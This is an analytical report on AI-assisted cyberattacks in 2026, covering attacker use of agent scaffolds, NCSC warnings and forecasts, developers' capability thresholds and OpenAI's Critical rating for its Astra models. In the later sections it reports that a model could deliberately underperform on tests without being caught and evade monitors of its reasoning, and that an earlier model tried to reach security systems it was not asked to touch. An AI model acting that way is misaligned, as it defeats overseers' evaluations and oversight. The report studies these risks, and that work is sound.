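Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Public scaffolds had made much of GTG-1002's set-up available to anyone who could download them.

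One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI throughout its operations, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. One of the criminals associated with the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In testing, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to take over the research section of Zero Energy, a well-protected range. The targets differ too much to compare the attackers' skill, but the case shows that a real organisation can be taken over faster than such a range, even by an attacker using an older and weaker model.

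Another attacker used a victim's stolen AI account for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Test reports calculate the cost of an attack from the tokens it uses, but an attacker using a stolen account doesn't pay for those tokens.

This report is easier to check than the one from 2025 because it includes indicators of compromise and malware names, and because one of the Russian group's methods matches a campaign that Microsoft had independently described in July. That makes Anthropic's observations more credible in general, though it doesn't confirm the details of GTG-1002.

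None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos models. Those models' safeguards may have kept attackers away, or the ordinary models may have been good enough for the attackers' purposes. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

### From record patching to a marked rise in attacks

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks and defence within months. Software makers then released fixes at record rates. By 22 September, according to Martin, nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

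The position was much the same when NCSC published its annual review in early November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, but experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation. Record patching is good evidence that AI finds flaws in real software, as the tests had suggested, but weaker evidence of danger, because a flaw that a defender finds first may never harm anyone. Organisations that install fixes late are most at risk, since a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

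*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) covers the year to 31 August 2026. In that year, NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials or deception of staff. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or exploitation of a remote-access service.

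Three weeks later, on 24 November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used scaffolds built for authorised security tests. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attacker a foothold in the network.

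NCSC had seen nothing new in the weaknesses the agents exploited or the tools they ran. Typical weaknesses included default passwords, services with no login and credentials that staff had left in published code. The change was in speed, persistence and cost, which NCSC attributed to combining the scaffolds with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models, possibly including some of the best, so attackers may not be using only weak models.

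The attackers' agents also tried everything they found and generated a lot of traffic, so defenders could easily detect them. NCSC said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Even so, attackers reportedly used one of these scaffolds to compromise the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the same scaffold.

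AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply while total exploitation stays roughly level. If attackers who used to work by hand switch to agents, *u* rises without any increase in *T*. NCSC may also have become better at recognising the scaffolds, which would raise *r*. Or total exploitation may have started to rise in the autumn, and the evidence took until late November to accumulate. NCSC gave no figures, so an outsider can't tell how much each of these contributed. The annual review doesn't cover the reported rise, because it ends the day before the rise began.

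Similarly, the finding that AI-assisted attacks are noisy is based on attacks that somebody noticed. A quiet agent is less likely to appear in NCSC's evidence, because the victim may never detect it or investigators may mistake it for a person. Test results are mixed. Agents in *AgentCyberRange* set off decoys, but a basic alerting system missed the agent that probed UK AISI's platform. An attack that NCSC's experts find noisy may still go unnoticed at a small company. Martin reports that NCSC also thinks future scaffolds may be stealthier.

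Faisal also cites an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, which was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions. CrowdStrike sells protection against such groups, but it also investigates many intrusions outside the UK. Its observation makes it less likely that the rise the agency saw is only a British pattern or a result of how the agency counts.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

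An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word leaked early and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

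By 26 October, five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

The attacks on the decoys show that at least some attackers had a working exploit, so technical skill wasn't the missing step. The emergency response probably mattered, because site owners had strong reasons to install the fixes at once and some had already put their sites out of attackers' reach. Since a widely publicized warning can prevent attacks, this case is a poor guide to what would happen with a flaw that got less attention.

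Five days is also too short to rule out serious harm. An attacker who broke in quietly might wait weeks before stealing data or demanding a ransom, and the victim might not know until then. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI-discovered flaws are harmless, though it illustrates how much can come between a working exploit and a large loss.

### NCSC's forecasts

In May 2025, before the recent jumps in test scores, NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient up to 2027, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. The first prediction looks right, based on Anthropic's cases and the November post. There was little visible evidence for the second in September 2026 and somewhat more by late November.

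In its annual review, NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 someone will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their operations. UK intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects attackers' goals to stay the same while their speed, scale and efficiency increase.

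The forecast about infrastructure could come true without much progress in AI. One ransomware attack in which a model wrote part of the malware might be enough, and two-thirds of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had already used a model to develop malware. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports a stronger forecast by the NCSC that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. The attacks of autumn 2026 already looked like an early version of this.

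Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also warned on 3 November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. This forecast is the easiest to test because next year's review will count incidents over a period that includes the autumn and winter.

NCSC officials have given different answers on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, Martin reports, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent works on systems that people depend on, so a mistake can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. The annual review says defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own the network, can change it and can decide what counts as normal behaviour.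 Both views can be right if defenders need more time before they can use AI safely, but the danger would then be greatest before they catch up.

On 1 December, NCSC's next assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, responded to test results from Zero Energy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency did not regard the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those below basic security standards, and that defenders could probably detect the attacks. It expects open models to reach similar ability during 2027.

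### Why observed attacks are easier than the tests

By December 2026, the best models could take over a network that experts had tried to secure and find unknown flaws in current software. The attacks NCSC described mostly relied on default passwords and old mistakes. In late 2025, Irregular attributed the lack of large, fully automated intrusions mainly to the models being bad at planning and recovering from errors. That was a good explanation then, but after the results on Zero Energy, it can't explain why attackers don't do more with the best models. It may still apply to the cheaper ones.

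One remaining explanation is that attackers don't need more advanced methods. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that most criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting flaws that are several years old. Real attacks are usually much simpler than competition puzzles. As of September, Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days and little evidence that attackers were routinely creating them with AI. This explanation fits well with the NCSC's observation in November that attackers with new tools had used them to find more of the same weaknesses.

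The argument is strongest for criminals who don't care who their victims are. If an agent can check thousands of organisations with little effort, it makes sense to move on from any that resist. The argument is weaker for a spy who needs data from one ministry. If that ministry has fixed its old flaws, the spy has a reason to pay for a better way in. Such attackers also have the most reason to stay hidden, so the public record is probably least complete for the hardest attacks.

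The other explanation is that adoption takes time. An attacker has to hear about a tool, get access to a suitable model and learn how far to trust it. GTG-1002 was active in September 2025 and NCSC dates the marked rise to September 2026, so a year passed between the first documented campaign of this kind and widespread use of similar methods. If the ability that GPT-6.2 Astra showed in November 2026 took as long to spread, it would appear in ordinary attacks in late 2027. One interval is very weak evidence for a forecast, and the delay could be shorter now that attackers already have scaffolds they can use with a new model.

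Limited access explains part of the delay. UK AISI tested the Astra models without their safeguards, but criminals can't normally buy them that way. Open-weight models are several months behind. Cost probably matters less than it seemed. Sanabria suggested in September that even a five-figure bill might discourage attackers, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168.

If attackers don't need harder methods, they should keep using the same ones until defenders fix the old weaknesses, and better models will mostly reduce the effort that familiar attacks take. If adoption is lagging, attackers should start to use harder methods even while the easy ones still work. The data from banned accounts shows a slight shift towards harder methods, from building malware to working inside a victim's network, but it ends in March 2026 and covers only one company's models.

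Both explanations are probably right, for different attackers. The absence of advanced AI attacks in the public record is evidence that frontier scores poorly predicted the attacks organisations faced in 2026. A more useful test for those attacks would measure how many weakly protected systems a cheap model can get into per dollar, and how many of their owners would notice. The absence isn't good evidence that test scores exaggerate what the models can do, because under either explanation hardly any observed attacker has tried to use the best models' full ability against a difficult target.

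## How companies and governments act on the results

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can see what attackers will do with it, so they rely heavily on test results. The leading AI companies have published rules for using these results. Most of the rules are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has promised stronger protections. Governments use the same results more loosely, mainly to advise organisations on how fast to improve their defences.

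### What the thresholds require

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares several kinds of threshold. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about but is very hard to estimate. Capability thresholds fall between these two, and companies use them most often for cyber risk.

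The Forum listed its members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026. OpenAI was still applying the same Critical threshold that autumn.

| Company and level | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
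| Anthropic | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by chaining new zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

OpenAI's thresholds describe feats that a tester could try to reproduce. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, so a test score can't show whether a model has reached it without an estimate of how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. Anthropic's depends on what counts as "significantly". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about such words, and that there is little agreement on how much security a term like "hardened target" implies. It also notes that the frameworks focus on unskilled attackers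 and contain little about experts, who could do the most harm.

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer is committed to adding safeguards and may also restrict further development or release. At OpenAI's Critical level, the added safeguards must cover development as well as release.

The companies broadly agree on how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum recommends combining several tests with other evidence, because a single result is unlikely to be decisive. It says testers should check whether the model is significantly better than existing resources at planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, extending access within a system, and attacking hardened targets on its own. The Forum admits that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough. Some tests have also become less useful. By the summer of 2026, the best models had essentially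 saturated Cybench and CyberGym, both of which Anthropic had cited in its published assessments.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Easy tests are more useful for ruling out a danger than for confirming one. A model that can't solve simple tasks is unlikely to manage a difficult intrusion alone, but a model that can solve them may still lack the other abilities an intrusion requires. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, for example, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate security skills but completed none of the long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. That result was good evidence that the model couldn't reliably take over a network without human guidance, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't help a person who supplied the guidance.

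The asymmetry follows from how often dangerous and harmless models pass a test. Let *π* be the probability that a model is dangerous before the test, *x* the share of dangerous models that would pass, and *y* the share of other models that would pass. Then

*P*(dangerous, given a fail) = *π*(1 − *x*) / (*π*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *y*))

*P*(dangerous, given a pass) = *πx* / (*πx* + (1 − *π*)*y*)

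With invented values for *x* and *y*, and a starting probability of 20%, three tests give these results:

| Test | *x* | *y* | Probability of danger after a fail | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 98% | 40% | 1% | 38% |
| The same test near saturation | 98% | 95% | 9% | 21% |
| Very hard test | 30% | 1% | 15% | 88% |

It is very reassuring when a model fails the easy test, but a pass leaves open whether the model is dangerous. Once nearly every model passes, a pass hardly changes the estimate of risk. The developer can then no longer point to a failed test, its simplest argument for safety, even though nothing has shown that the new model is dangerous.

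One response is to build harder tests. Passing a very hard test is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing it is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because many dangerous models would fail too. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the Elite challenges in FrontierCyber, but could still do serious damage with the abilities it showed on the other challenges. Hard tests can also become obsolete quickly, as Zero Energy did.

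The other response is to add, as a precaution, the protections a dangerous model would need before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. This takes time and may keep a useful tool from defenders, but it doesn't require a test that can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

Ruling out a danger also assumes that the model tried. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. If deliberate failure lowered *x* on the easy test from 98% to 80%, the probability of danger after a fail would rise from about 1% to 8%. OpenAI's finding doesn't show that the model underperforms unprompted, but a low score from a model that can hide its ability is less reassuring than the same score from an older one.

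### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra before looking for firmer evidence of what the model could do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that early results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI restricted the model's network and tool access, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring all its work as an agent, including in training and tests. It also paused internal activities with the model that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

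On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It based this on benchmarks and expert assessments, including the perfect score on ExploitBench, the follow-up test on newer flaws, and the attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

In November, OpenAI extended the Critical rating it had given GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety document published with the new models, separates the tests that informed the Critical assessment from "additional informational assessments". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's conclusion that both models meet the threshold. It also describes them as the most capable models OpenAI had released for cybersecurity, so they deserve the rating if GPT-6 Astra did.

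Whether GPT-6 Astra met the threshold depends on which half of it one considers. The half about zero-days requires success against many hardened critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI's most impressive examples came from expert-led sessions and involved one browser and one operating system. Irregular, which tested the model more widely, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's plain-language summary is less demanding than the threshold, since it refers to "well-protected systems" and to a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which would still allow a person to lead the session.

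The half about complete attacks has better support, most of which arrived later. According to Constantin, UK AISI said that its range results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. On Zero Energy, the agents received a goal, found a route that nobody had planted and devised experiments along the way, which is close to what this half describes. It is again doubtful whether the network counts as "hardened", because a configuration mistake gave the agents a head start and nobody was watching the network. Meta's threshold is more concrete. It requires the automated takeover of a corporate-scale environment protected by best practice, such as full patching. Zero Energy lacked the updates released from September onwards, so it would have fallen slightly short of full patching.

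Either half is enough for a Critical rating, and the evidence can reasonably be read as meeting the second. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra just before its release on 17 November and published the results on 1 December. People outside the two organisations therefore didn't see the best evidence for the rating until two weeks after the release.

### The safeguards at release

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical, but it must first judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", both from people misusing the model and from the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for. It made that judgement for GPT-6 Astra and released the model on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating.

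OpenAI released a more limited version than the one it had rated. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes a model restricted to defensive work such as reviewing code, with exploit creation blocked. OpenAI planned to give trusted users more access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announces a separate model for finding and fixing flaws, which the company added in November and also offers through Daybreak.

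For everyone else, OpenAI relies on the model to refuse harmful requests, separate filters to check for misuse, and stricter limits on accounts that look risky. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and account limits should stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse, but OpenAI didn't give a comparable figure for all three protections together in its September announcements.

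OpenAI also tested for harmful actions that no user requested. It gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and left tempting security systems within reach. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI modelled the test on the Hugging Face incident, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of temptation.

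GPT-6.2 Astra was better protected in some ways, but OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models were worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, and it adjusted what they refuse in response. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly fixed. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value in the cases that matter, though monitors that also see the model's actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

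UK AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for its tests, so its results confirm that the model needs strong safeguards but don't show whether the existing ones are strong enough. Once a developer accepts that a model has crossed the highest threshold, further capability tests can do little to justify releasing it. The case for release then depends on tests of the safeguards, and most of the public evidence about those comes from OpenAI itself.

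### Government responses

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day UK AISI published the results. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

This is sensible advice even for someone who doubts that the result would carry over to a defended company. Removing an unnecessary internet-facing service takes little work and protects against human attackers too. Patching quickly is harder because a rushed fix can break something, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already turned a newly published fix into a working exploit within five hours. The advice fits the attacks of autumn 2026 better than it fits the test it is based on. Zero Energy mostly measured what agents could do once inside a network, whereas reducing internet exposure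 helps keep them out. An organisation worried specifically about that result would also want barriers between its machines and someone to investigate alerts at night.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had made a similar case in November. Martin says Horne believes the danger comes from old weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and attackers can now find at scale, rather than from new methods of attack.

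*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 8 July that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models, and that the standards might appear that week. The article predates the deadline, so it can't show whether the agencies met it, but it explains why they needed new tests. David Slater, a co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, said that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and that the company had dismissed those tests by late 2025. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, which gives it a reason to call the alternatives useless, but the scores on Cybench and CyberGym support his claim.

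If a government kept its test tasks classified, developers couldn't train on them, even by accident, and the tasks could include details of real attacks that the government would never publish. But independent researchers couldn't look for broken tasks or cheating, both of which they have found in public benchmarks. A company might also learn that its model had failed without learning enough to fix the problem.

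### Who judges the thresholds

A developer has a conflict of interest when it writes its own threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. Interpreting the threshold strictly can delay a product worth billions of dollars, and the wording allows a looser interpretation. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets and kept GPT-6 Astra at the High level. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that subjective terms make it hard to compare companies, and suggests that the industry agree on what "significant" uplift and "state of the art" security mean. Shared definitions would help, but the Forum represents the companies that have this conflict of interest.

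One point in favour of the present system is that OpenAI chose the stricter reading. It disclosed its concern before it had finished testing, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. That is evidence of good faith, but the evidence would be stronger if a Critical rating had kept the model off the market. Some customers may even take the rating as a recommendation, and critics had dismissed Anthropic's similar warnings about Mythos Preview as marketing.

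Developers can also argue that they know their models best and have to act before an outside body could finish an investigation. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls within a day of deciding that it could not rule out the Critical level, at a time when few outsiders could have tested the model. This is a good reason to let developers impose precautions on their own, but a much weaker reason to let them decide alone whether those precautions are sufficient, because a release can usually wait a few weeks for a second opinion.

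Outside testing is the most persuasive reply. Irregular published a finding that fits poorly with OpenAI's rating, even though it worked with OpenAI on the tests and praised the company's commitment to them. UK AISI has no product to sell, so its agreement makes the rating for GPT-6.2 Astra more credible than OpenAI's word alone. But both tested what the model could do without its safeguards, and OpenAI still decided whether those safeguards were good enough for release.
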